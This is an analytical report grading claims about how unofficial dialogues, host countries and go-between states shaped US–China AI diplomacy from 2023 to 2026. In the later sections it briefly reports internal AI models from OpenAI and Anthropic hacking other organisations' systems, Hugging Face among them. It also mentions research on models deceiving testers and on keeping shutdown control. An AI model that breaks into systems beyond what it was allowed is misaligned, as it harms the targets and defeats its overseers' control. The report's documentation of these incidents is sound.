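The evidence rules out the idea that the United States got the principle of human control from unofficial talks. Shanahan's claim that the agreement was possible only because of these talks gets a C, since it rests on the word of participants. The "only" is the weakest part, because officials negotiated the wording for about a year and Shanahan would have to show that they would have failed without the talks. He had retired from the military in 2020 and watched the negotiation from outside. The claim that the talks made the principle familiar to some experts who advise the Chinese government is much more plausible, though it also gets a C.

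The unofficial talks cannot by themselves explain the timing of China's agreement. Both of the main dialogues on military AI were active when China failed to agree at Woodside, when it declined the Seoul text and when it accepted the principle in Lima.

Other circumstances did change between 2023 and 2024. The official negotiators had another year, and Lima was the last chance for an agreement with Biden. In Seoul, China would have been joining a long declaration on military AI, drafted largely by others, and could have objected to any part of it, whereas in Lima it was agreeing to one sentence, as an equal, with the American president. Chinese officials may also have slowly changed their minds, helped by their own experts, but nobody has produced evidence of this. The claim that the talks made the agreement happen sooner gets a D.

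The Lima sentence is closer in wording to the Brookings version than to the official Western texts of 2022, which at first seems to be stronger evidence that unofficial talks produced the agreement.

| Source | Date | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States | July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions |
| U.S. Department of Defense | October 2022 | The same range of actions, with a human "in the loop" |
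| Brookings | Early 2024 | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Lima statement | November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

China accepted a narrower commitment in Lima than the one Washington had made for itself in 2022. Suppose a computer system scans satellite data, mistakes a civilian rocket for an attack and sends a warning straight to the president, who orders a launch. This would break the 2022 commitment, because no human checked the warning that informed the decision, but it would satisfy the Lima wording, because the president still made the decision. The Lima sentence also leaves out what happens after the order, which the word "executing" had covered in the 2022 texts.

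Somebody therefore shortened the formula, and the negotiators could have taken the shorter version from Brookings or found it elsewhere. In 2021 the commission had written only about who may "authorize" the use of nuclear weapons, and in his May 2024 appeal Dean also spoke of who makes the decision. "The decision to use nuclear weapons" is also how most people would put it in English. Negotiators who were having trouble with a long formula might have cut it down to the part nobody could refuse. The claim that Brookings influenced the wording gets a D. It could be tested against the drafts that the two governments exchanged in 2024.

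The sentence on military AI probably came from a Chinese government text. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called on countries, especially major ones, to take a prudent and responsible attitude to AI in the military field. The foreign ministry's version of the Lima sentence is nearly identical, including the unusual pairing of "prudent" and "responsible". The nuclear sentence has no such match in an earlier document by one of the negotiating parties. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that China often resisted the word "responsible" in this context as politically charged, though it was evidently more willing to accept the word in its own phrasing.

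### The military contacts of 2023

The evidence that unofficial talks had influence is better for the military contacts that Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restore, a subject that had little to do with AI. Sarah Beran told NPR that American officials floated ideas in Track 2 meetings, then "took it back into the formal channels" and negotiated. The claim that the US government used unofficial meetings to test its terms gets a B.

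Beran's account deserves more weight than Shanahan's mainly because she was on the National Security Council staff at the time and could see what the government wanted to learn from the meetings and what it did next. Shanahan was outside the government and had to infer from the result in Lima that his conversations had reached decision-makers. For Lima, equivalent testimony would be a Biden official recalling that the Americans had tried the nuclear sentence on Chinese experts before proposing it to the foreign ministry.

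She also claims less. She describes two steps, floating ideas and then negotiating, and she took part in the process herself. She credits the formal negotiation, which someone trying to exaggerate the value of Track 2 would have had little reason to do. However, her new job at an organisation that runs such dialogues gives her an interest in their reputation, and she was speaking almost three years after the events. Confirmation from a Chinese official or an American memo from 2023 would remove most of the doubt about her account.

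Even if her account is accurate, it leaves out which dialogues the officials used, how the Chinese participants responded and whether Washington changed its proposals as a result. The ideas she describes began inside the US government, and officials used the unofficial meetings to test them. If the Chinese experts only listened politely, the officials may have learned nothing and negotiated as they had planned.

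Her account also cannot show that the contacts would have stayed suspended without Track 2. American officials had been openly asking to restore them. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, raised the issue in Beijing in June 2023 but left without an agreement. One obstacle was that China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, and Beijing would not let him meet his American counterpart until they were lifted. China removed him from office on 24 October, three weeks before the Woodside summit. Xi was also about to make his first visit to the United States in six years and had reason to want it to go well. These events explain the date of the announcement better than the Track 2 discussions do, so the claim that Track 2 hastened the resumption gets a D.

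Unofficial talks are more likely to have affected the terms, given what Beran says the officials were testing. By the Lima meeting, the two countries had resumed high-level military communications, policy talks between their defence ministries and meetings on safety at sea, according to the White House. They had also begun contacts between theatre commanders, the senior officers who direct operations in a region and would be the first to deal with a collision between ships or aircraft. Washington had long wanted such contacts. If notes from an unofficial meeting in 2023 showed a Chinese participant explaining which commander could take the call, and the next American proposal named him, the claim that Track 2 shaped the terms would rise to an A.

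## What have host countries and go-between states contributed to AI diplomacy?

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside that their governments should discuss AI, and their officials arranged the first round of talks directly. Jake Sullivan made the arrangements during a visit to Bangkok in January 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *China & USA Meet In Geneva* (2024). The delegations met in Geneva that May, and AP reported on the day that it was "not immediately clear" why they were meeting there.

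### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

About nine officials each from the United States and China talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation.

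American accounts agree that the delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander add that the discussion therefore drifted into politics and trade. In his conversation with Edelman, Hass called the meeting "shambolic" because of this mismatch, which he blamed on poor preparation.

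The lists of participants do not fully support this account. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) names China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator among the bodies present. China therefore sent the agencies that write most of its AI rules, while the two leaders of the "technical" American team held national security and diplomatic posts.

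The delegations differed more clearly in purpose. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that the department that manages relations with the United States led the Chinese side, with the technology agencies in support. It suggests Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. In the Chinese account of the meeting, which Geopolitechs translated, China asked for the United Nations to lead on AI governance and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

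Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* had reported beforehand that nobody expected "deliverables", so the lack of an agreement is not in itself a sign of failure. It is more telling that the two governments held no second round while Biden was president. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparatory work, but that work led up to the presidents' decision in November 2023 to hold talks. It did not settle what the delegations would discuss six months later, so it does not contradict Hass's complaint about preparation.

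Switzerland could supply a discreet location outside both countries, but it had no control over who came or what they wanted. A facilitator might have asked each government in advance for its list of participants and questions, as Algerian diplomats did with Washington and Tehran in 1980, and discovered the mismatch weeks earlier. That would not necessarily have resolved it. Singer says Washington rejected any exchange of "chips for safety" in 2024, so a facilitator could at best have persuaded the Chinese side to state its complaint briefly and move on. There is no sign that either government asked the Swiss to try. The claim that Switzerland influenced the AI talks gets a D.

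Switzerland did more a year later, when Washington and Beijing were fighting a trade war. Swissinfo's *China–US tariff talks place Swiss diplomacy on centre stage* reports that the Swiss foreign ministry confirmed it had approached both governments to persuade them to talk in Geneva. The delegations met at the Swiss ambassador's residence in May 2025, and the American team afterwards partly credited the venue for the constructive talks (Dupraz-Dobias, 2025). That supports a B for the claim that the Swiss venue helped the tariff talks, though praising one's host is also ordinary politeness, and both governments had strong economic reasons to make progress.

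### Who wanted China at Bletchley?

Britain had much more control over its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, because it chose the guests and had a text for them to sign. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had sought Biden's backing during a visit to Washington that June, which BNN Bloomberg (2023) took as a sign of Britain's status as a junior partner.

The British government first described the event as a meeting of "like-minded countries", which would have excluded China, but by September ministers had changed their minds. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed China's invitation and said that Britain could not protect its public from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. The timing was awkward because news had just emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing,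 which he denied. Cleverly and the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, also defended the decision to the Financial Times, and Dowden said the government was still "working through" what part China would play.

Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor and fellow Conservative, wrote to him asking him to reconsider the invitation and work with allies instead. Air Street Press, an investor's blog, cited reports that the European Union, the United States and Japan had also objected. The blog opposed the invitation and did not name the reports, so this is weak evidence, but if the United States did firmly object, Britain took a bigger risk than it admitted.

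A week before the summit, Sunak answered his critics in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), arguing that no strategy for AI could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers". The public record therefore shows that the prime minister and two senior ministers pressed for China's attendance, but not who had persuaded them to abandon the "like-minded" list.

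On 1 November the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared a stage. Their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that the most advanced AI systems could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and called for international cooperation. In his speech, Wu also defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop AI. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports that one analyst interpreted Wu's second point as a reference to American chip controls, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

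The second day was for a smaller group, and Britain's list of participants did not include China. China's science ministry then announced that Wu had attended the senior meeting, although he was not in the group photograph, according to The Japan Times (2023). Britain declined to explain. The arrangement may have been clumsy, but it would have suited a host that wanted to include China in the discussion without making its presence visible to critics.

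The claim that Britain brought China into a joint statement with the United States gets an A. Sunak said in advance that he would push for the first international statement on these risks, the invitation is on record, and both governments signed. It is also unusually clear what would have happened without Britain's decision to invite China, because the summit's original plan did not include it. Officials must have negotiated most of the declaration beforehand, since it came out on the opening day, but the British drafts and the Chinese and American comments on them are not public. Those documents could show whether Britain helped the two rivals get past a disagreement or merely chose wording that nobody objected to.

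Sunak also proposed that the countries at the summit nominate an expert panel to report on the state of AI science. His proposal became the international report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, and the United States and China each nominated a member of its first advisory panel. Britain's part in creating the report also gets an A, but any claim that the report changed American or Chinese policy gets a D.

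Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, describes Britain at the Bletchley summit as a "bridge between Washington and Beijing". He notes that Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit and that concern about catastrophic risks has since grown in China. The praise is evidence that China liked being invited. No Chinese official has said that the summit changed a policy, so the claim that it did gets no more than a C. The claim that Bletchley led to the Woodside agreement on AI talks two weeks later gets a D because the US and Chinese governments were already preparing for their presidents' meeting.

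How much a host can achieve depends partly on whether AI risk can be separated from the rest of the rivalry. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, argued in Henshall's article that it can, and pointed out that Washington and Moscow had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while they were on bad terms. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security was more doubtful, saying American diplomats often complain that China puts its wider contest with the United States ahead of common concerns such as climate and biological risk. The Geneva meeting six months later fits Drexel's account better. But a Chinese official could reasonably reply that chip controls are AI policy too, and that Washington had decided which AI issues counted as common concerns.

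### The later summits and what each power would sign

Other countries took over the series Britain had started. The Netherlands and South Korea had already begun a separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

| Host and date | Subject | Endorsements of the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, February 2023 | Military AI | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
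| Britain, November 2023 | AI safety | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, May 2024 | AI safety | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| South Korea, September 2024 | Military AI | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| France, February 2025 | AI in general | About 60 countries | No | Yes |
| Spain, February 2026 | Military AI | 35 countries | No | No |
| India, February 2026 | AI in general | More than 80 countries | Yes | Yes |

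South Korea and Britain co-hosted the May 2024 summit. Leaders met online on the first day without China, and ministers met in Seoul on the second day with a Chinese delegation present. The ministers' statement went further than Bletchley by naming dangerous capabilities, including help with making chemical or biological weapons and the autonomous replication discussed earlier. It also supported work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. China gave no detailed public reason for not joining the statement. It may have disliked the content, or disliked joining a process that had excluded it from the leaders' session.

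At the Seoul summit, sixteen AI developers promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would treat as intolerable. Zhipu AI, a Beijing company, made the same commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The claim that the hosts got a Chinese developer and its American competitors to make the same promises gets an A. Zhipu's promise does not bind the Chinese government, though, and no official text makes it a basis for agreement with Washington.

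The positions reversed in Paris, where China endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States and Britain refused. American policy had changed with the new administration, and even a skilled host could do little about that. Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to warn against excessive regulation.

The two summits of February 2026 make a useful comparison because they were held close together, under the same two presidents. In A Coruña, Spain, both powers declined a set of principles on military AI covering human responsibility, chains of command, testing and training. About two weeks later, in New Delhi, both endorsed a declaration that focused on spreading the benefits of AI and relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the Delhi summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. His government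 could still endorse the declaration because the declaration required so little.

India therefore gets an A for obtaining both powers' endorsements and a D for influencing what either power does. Its importance to Washington may also have helped, since refusing India's text at India's first AI summit would have been a snub. But in most of these cases, the subject mattered more than the host's standing. Both powers endorsed broad statements about opportunity more readily than specific statements about weapons.

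### Three attempts at a text on military AI

At the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, the Dutch hosts invited China but not Russia, which had invaded Ukraine a year earlier. The resulting "call to action" asked governments to develop and use military AI responsibly and to keep discussing it. The United States and China both endorsed it, so the Netherlands and South Korea succeeded in bringing them into a common text.

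The State Department used the same summit to launch its own political declaration on military AI, with more detailed commitments on testing, training and oversight. China has not joined it. The summit gave American officials an audience for a national proposal, and governments that had endorsed the hosts' general text then had to decide whether to accept Washington's as well. One risk for a host is that a rival can come to see a neutral conference as serving the other side.

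For the Seoul round in September 2024, South Korea brought in the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Regional consultations, including one in Singapore that February, let states outside the great-power rivalry comment before the main meeting. The resulting "blueprint" was more concrete than the call to action, and China refused it.

The claim that the Seoul summit influenced the Lima agreement gets a D. China accepted human control of nuclear weapons in Lima two months after the summit, but the Seoul blueprint used the long Western formula of 2022 rather than the narrower Lima wording. China's refusal to endorse the blueprint could still have shown American officials that the long formula would fail, though they probably knew that from their direct negotiations.

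At the REAIM conference in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would be better off if all showed restraint but each fears being the only one to do so. For example, if China and the United States each test an autonomous weapon for two years before using it, both are safer than if neither had tested. If only one of them waits, the other has the weapon two years earlier. Governments can escape the dilemma if they can check on each other or punish whoever breaks the rules. A conference host can't provide either of these, and the REAIM texts contain no inspections or penalties.

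In discussing the talks between Washington and Beijing, RSIS (2024), from a Singaporean school of international studies, similarly concluded that governments cannot fully separate dialogue on a specific issue like AI from the wider state of their relations. REAIM provides some evidence for this, since both powers endorsed its text in 2023 but refused to in 2026, while their military competition in AI intensified. But the texts also became more specific over that period, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to politics and how much to content.

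### Singapore's research priorities

Singapore avoided much of this difficulty by asking scientists for a list of research topics instead of governments for commitments. In April 2025 it held an AI safety conference with more than 100 people, timed to coincide with a major machine-learning conference that many of them were already attending. American and Chinese researchers took part, along with staff from leading AI companies and several governments' safety institutes. Chinese participants could also visit briefly without a visa, which made Singapore a more practical meeting place than most Western cities.

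The document they produced, the Singapore Consensus, divides safety research into three areas:

- Assessing risk, for example by measuring whether a model has dangerous abilities before anyone releases it.
- Building trustworthy systems, which includes specifying what a system should do and checking that it does so.
- Controlling systems in use, by monitoring them and keeping the ability to intervene or shut them down.

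The document also explains why competitors might share some of this work. A company gains nothing if a rival's system causes a disaster that discredits the whole industry. The document compares AI developers with aircraft manufacturers, which compete for orders but exchange safety information. This argument is stronger for a method of detecting that a model is deceiving its testers, which would help everyone, than for a method of making a model follow instructions more reliably, which would also make the model a better product or weapon.

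Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped organise the conference, credited Singapore's good relations with both East and West. He also thought Singapore had its own reason to bring the leading countries together, since it did not expect to build the most powerful systems but would be affected by them. The claim that Singapore enabled researchers from both countries to agree on common priorities gets an A, because the text and its contributors are public. Agreement would have been harder to reach in Washington or Beijing, though some of the same scientists had already agreed on similar points through the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

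Nobody has traced the consensus into a government decision, so its influence on policy gets a D. The closest parallel is in Singer's 2026 proposals for official talks, where he recommends starting with ways to test models for extreme risks and to organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. But he could have taken that idea from dozens of places. Singer also says neither side should reveal how it tries to extract sensitive data from models, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could make a model more dangerous. This limit matters for any host of technical exchanges.

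### Two resolutions at the United Nations

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States had written and led it, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, which more than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored.

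The American resolution encouraged governments to manage risks throughout an AI system's life and to protect human rights. The Chinese one asked for a "non-discriminatory" environment for AI development, a word that also expressed China's objection to export controls. Both were non-binding and covered only non-military AI. DesPardes' *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* interprets the Chinese resolution as partly an answer to the American one, and argues that each power wanted the rest of the world to see it engaging in dialogue.

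China and the United States each sponsored the other's resolution, which looks like a bargain. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called the two texts complementary and said he appreciated the American role. His remarks suggest that the delegations dealt with each other directly in New York, where both have large missions. The exchange may also have been tacit, because a government that had just received its rival's support would have looked petty if it refused to do the same.

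The other sponsors probably influenced each power's decision to support its rival's text. More than 100 countries had backed the American text, many of them developing countries whose support China wanted, and a Chinese refusal would have annoyed them. The United States faced the same pressure over the Chinese text in July. This explanation fits the voting and sponsorship records, but no American or Chinese official has confirmed it. The claim that the other sponsors led either power to support its rival's text gets a D.

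Each power then set up a "group of friends", an informal club of UN delegations interested in a subject, with an African partner. The United States and Morocco, which had worked closely together on the March resolution, launched one on AI for sustainable development in June 2024. China and Zambia launched theirs, on international cooperation in building AI capacity, that December, and representatives of more than 80 countries attended its first meeting.

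Zambia fits the definition of a go-between state only loosely. It helps present a Chinese priority to other developing countries, which may be more willing to listen when an African government co-chairs. It also gains influence over how that priority develops and a claim on any training or equipment that follows. But China openly co-leads the group, so Zambia gives Beijing no deniability, and the group addresses the developing world. The claim that Zambia helped China gather support gets a C at most, since it rests on the organisers' own descriptions. The claim that Zambia helped Washington and Beijing reach an understanding gets a D, as does the same claim about Morocco.

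### Geneva as a permanent meeting place

Smaller countries had more say over the text in the next UN negotiation. Costa Rica and Spain facilitated the talks on an August 2025 resolution that created an independent scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They consulted the member states and revised the draft until the General Assembly could adopt it without a vote. Their role in the text gets an A, but they were reconciling the views of all UN members, and the American–Chinese disagreement was only part of that task.

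The agreement only partly held. In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the Assembly's appointment of the panel's 40 members. A UN meeting is not neutral between the United States and China, because China has long wanted the UN to lead on AI governance and attending concedes something to its view of who should make the rules.

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand participants from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, spoke there for some 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland was chairing. He asked for AI governance firmly based on human rights, with a real role for participants outside government. China does not belong to the coalition and prefers governments to be in charge. Switzerland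 is militarily neutral but takes a position on how the world should govern AI. The dialogue gets a D for its effect on relations between Washington and Beijing.

Rösti also announced that Switzerland would hold the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027. The Swiss government has budgeted nearly six million francs and chosen the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry out its plans. Her background suits the role because scientists from rival states have worked at CERN for decades. Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026) reported that Parmelin called India a key partner for the summit. Switzerland will control the agenda and guest list, which it did not do in May 2024.

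### Has any country carried AI proposals between Washington and Beijing?

There is no known documented case of a third country carrying an AI proposal between the United States and China. Britain came closest in 2023, when it drafted a declaration that both had to accept. But the declaration was a British project signed by 28 countries, and nothing published shows Britain taking an American offer to China or returning with a Chinese answer. Singer's description of Britain as a bridge refers to its power to bring countries together.

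Pakistan, Oman and Algeria had served as go-betweens for governments that could not easily meet. American and Chinese officials could meet directly, and Sullivan had a regular channel to the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi. Using a go-between would have revealed to a third government what each side wanted, for little benefit. If either government wanted to test an idea it could later disown, it could do so through the unofficial dialogues, whose participants have no national interest in becoming indispensable.

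A country could still have secretly carried messages about AI between the United States and China. Oman's role between the United States and Iran stayed hidden for more than a year, and a country that hoped to carry more messages would have good reason to keep quiet. The most likely time for this would have been the gap between official AI talks, from May 2024 to September 2026. By the end of that gap, though, Trump and Xi had settled the matter face to face in Beijing, and their officials held the next round in New York.

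## Did intermediaries matter when official AI talks resumed in 2026?

For more than a year, the Trump administration showed little interest in discussing AI with China. Jake Sullivan had advised the incoming team to continue the Biden administration's dialogue, but found its view "far more laissez-faire", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government.

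The administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that many people in government and industry saw it as a cyberweapon. On 10 May, three days before Trump's visit to Beijing began, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China to discuss AI.

### The talks from May to November

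After the Beijing summit, Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of its three most important achievements. He expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to Concordia's newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed, without giving a timetable, that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The talks began four months later.

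On 20 September Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in New York. Bessent proposed that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Greer said the talks left out chip export controls, which had dominated the 2024 Geneva meeting. Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not immediately answer the proposal. On the American side, the decision still lay with Trump, according to *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026).

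The presidents met at the White House on 24 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) records Xi's view that the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". By 26 September both governments had announced the dialogue and the incident channel. They had also agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

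The American and Chinese accounts of these meetings differ, and so do their accounts of the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks to come on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments, with no stated agenda |
| New York, September | Bessent proposed mutual warnings of serious incidents | Constructive exchanges on AI-related issues, with no mention of the proposal |
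| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | An AI dialogue and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi called for AI to remain under human control |

The difference in names comes from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Xi's visit. According to Berkowitz, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's report on the same agreement called it artificial intelligence. Most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any human, so an official who took "SI incident" literally might not use the channel to report a dangerous failure of a more ordinary system. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had compiled their glossaries to expose this kind of misunderstanding.

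The governments also disagreed about how the dialogue fit into wider AI diplomacy. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was ready to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance, Xinhua reported. In mid-November, the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. China's foreign ministry responded that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

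It is unclear whether the dialogue round planned for November took place. On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due. The governments may have held it quietly, postponed it, or counted the presidents' discussion in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. No public report of a separate round is known up to early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

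### Why did the governments start talking again?

The simplest explanation for the resumed talks is alarm about Mythos in both capitals. Officials involved said before the Beijing summit that this alarm had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The same article reports that Bessent, who went on to lead the talks with China, heard about the danger when he met the heads of America's largest banks and learned how vulnerable the banks were. He then advised his colleagues that the government should review future models before release.

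Mythos had a similar effect in China. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited it on 13 May as an example of how quickly AI was advancing. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as a State Department official, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Sullivan thought Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had accepted the need for cooperation in 2023 with little urgency, and that "their level of urgency and their stake in it has gone up".

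Unofficial talks explain the timing less well. Experts had called for official dialogue before Mythos appeared. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official talks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, and Fu Ying, who had helped to set up the unofficial Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had also continued to meet. If unofficial efforts had been enough, the official talks could have resumed months earlier. Even Sullivan, who could brief the new administration directly, had failed to persuade it.

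Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said just before the summit that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. His colleague Scott Kennedy is a prominent advocate of unofficial dialogue, so Mehta would probably have noticed if think tanks had been winning the argument inside the government.

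Unofficial talks could still have made the two governments more prepared to act once Mythos had alarmed them. For example, Chinese officials who had read years of reports from Tsinghua's experts would have had less to learn about loss of control. But no official has described such an effect, so the claim that unofficial talks helped restart official ones gets a D.

A second shock came in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents came too late to explain the May agreement, but they may help explain what Washington proposed in September. In May Bessent had talked mainly about stopping non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, and he was still raising that subject in late August. By 20 September his main proposal was a warning system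 for incidents. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also pointed to the growing number of incidents when she called it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks.

It also helped that the presidents expected to meet up to four times in 2026, and each meeting needed something to announce. A warning line suited Trump particularly well because it places no limits on American companies. He said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party sees the greatest danger in an American laboratory releasing a model too hastily. If so, Beijing would want the earliest possible warning. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators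 argued that Washington sought the talks because it feared losing its lead. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes the opposite worry, that Beijing would use its claim to be behind to win concessions.

The trade negotiations explain the form of the AI talks better than why they were held. The New York meeting was the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry announced the AI discussion as part of it, according to Global Times. In May, experts at Fudan University had described the trade teams as a relatively frequent and stable channel. They expected AI talks in that channel to lean towards trade issues, including export controls, but Greer kept those controls off the agenda in September.

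Third countries had little to do because the trade teams handled the AI talks. The two delegations already met regularly on their presidents' instructions, and they knew each other well. They held all their known AI discussions in the United States or China. The nearest thing to an outside host was JPMorgan, which took no part in the talks but lent its New York headquarters because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of the area.

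Beijing did not need an intermediary to set out its conditions either. In early September, Chinese state television published a post that many observers interpreted as the government's terms. Those terms would require Washington to distinguish genuine security threats from mere competition and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, used the post to design its recommendations for the talks, so it was reacting to a message that Beijing had already made public.

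### Who first proposed an incident channel?

Several experts proposed an incident channel shortly before the two governments agreed to one, which makes it tempting to credit them. The order of events makes this much less convincing:

- **November 2023:** Xi and Wang Yi seemed convinced at the Woodside summit that the two governments needed an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, which quotes Sullivan on their attitude.
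- **Probably 2024:** An article in China-US Focus suggested an "AI Incidents Hotline" as an alternative to a treaty that neither government was likely to negotiate.
- **10 May 2026:** The senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel on AI like those it had with China on other subjects.
- **12–14 May 2026:** Xiao Qian recommended "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University recommended incident reporting and early warning.
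- **Summer 2026:** Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, published a detailed design from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).
- **Early September 2026:** Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed a standing body to agree on definitions, set up warning procedures and review incidents afterwards. The Center for American Progress asked for an "AI red phone".
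- **20 September 2026:** Bessent proposed mutual warnings to the Chinese delegation.

The American government had therefore announced its interest before Xiao, Cai, IAPS or the Center for American Progress published these proposals. Officials could also have thought of the channel themselves, since a line for AI is an obvious extension of the hotlines Washington set up with Moscow in 1963 and with Beijing in the late 1990s.

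The idea for the channel could still have come from an unofficial source before Woodside. In 2021, for example, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 US–Soviet agreement about naval encounters. Anyone who played the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue's accident scenarios would also have seen why a warning line would be useful, but the dialogue is not known to have produced a joint proposal for one, and Xiao made hers under her own name. Nobody has traced the Woodside idea to any of this work, so the claim that unofficial experts supplied the idea of the channel gets a D.

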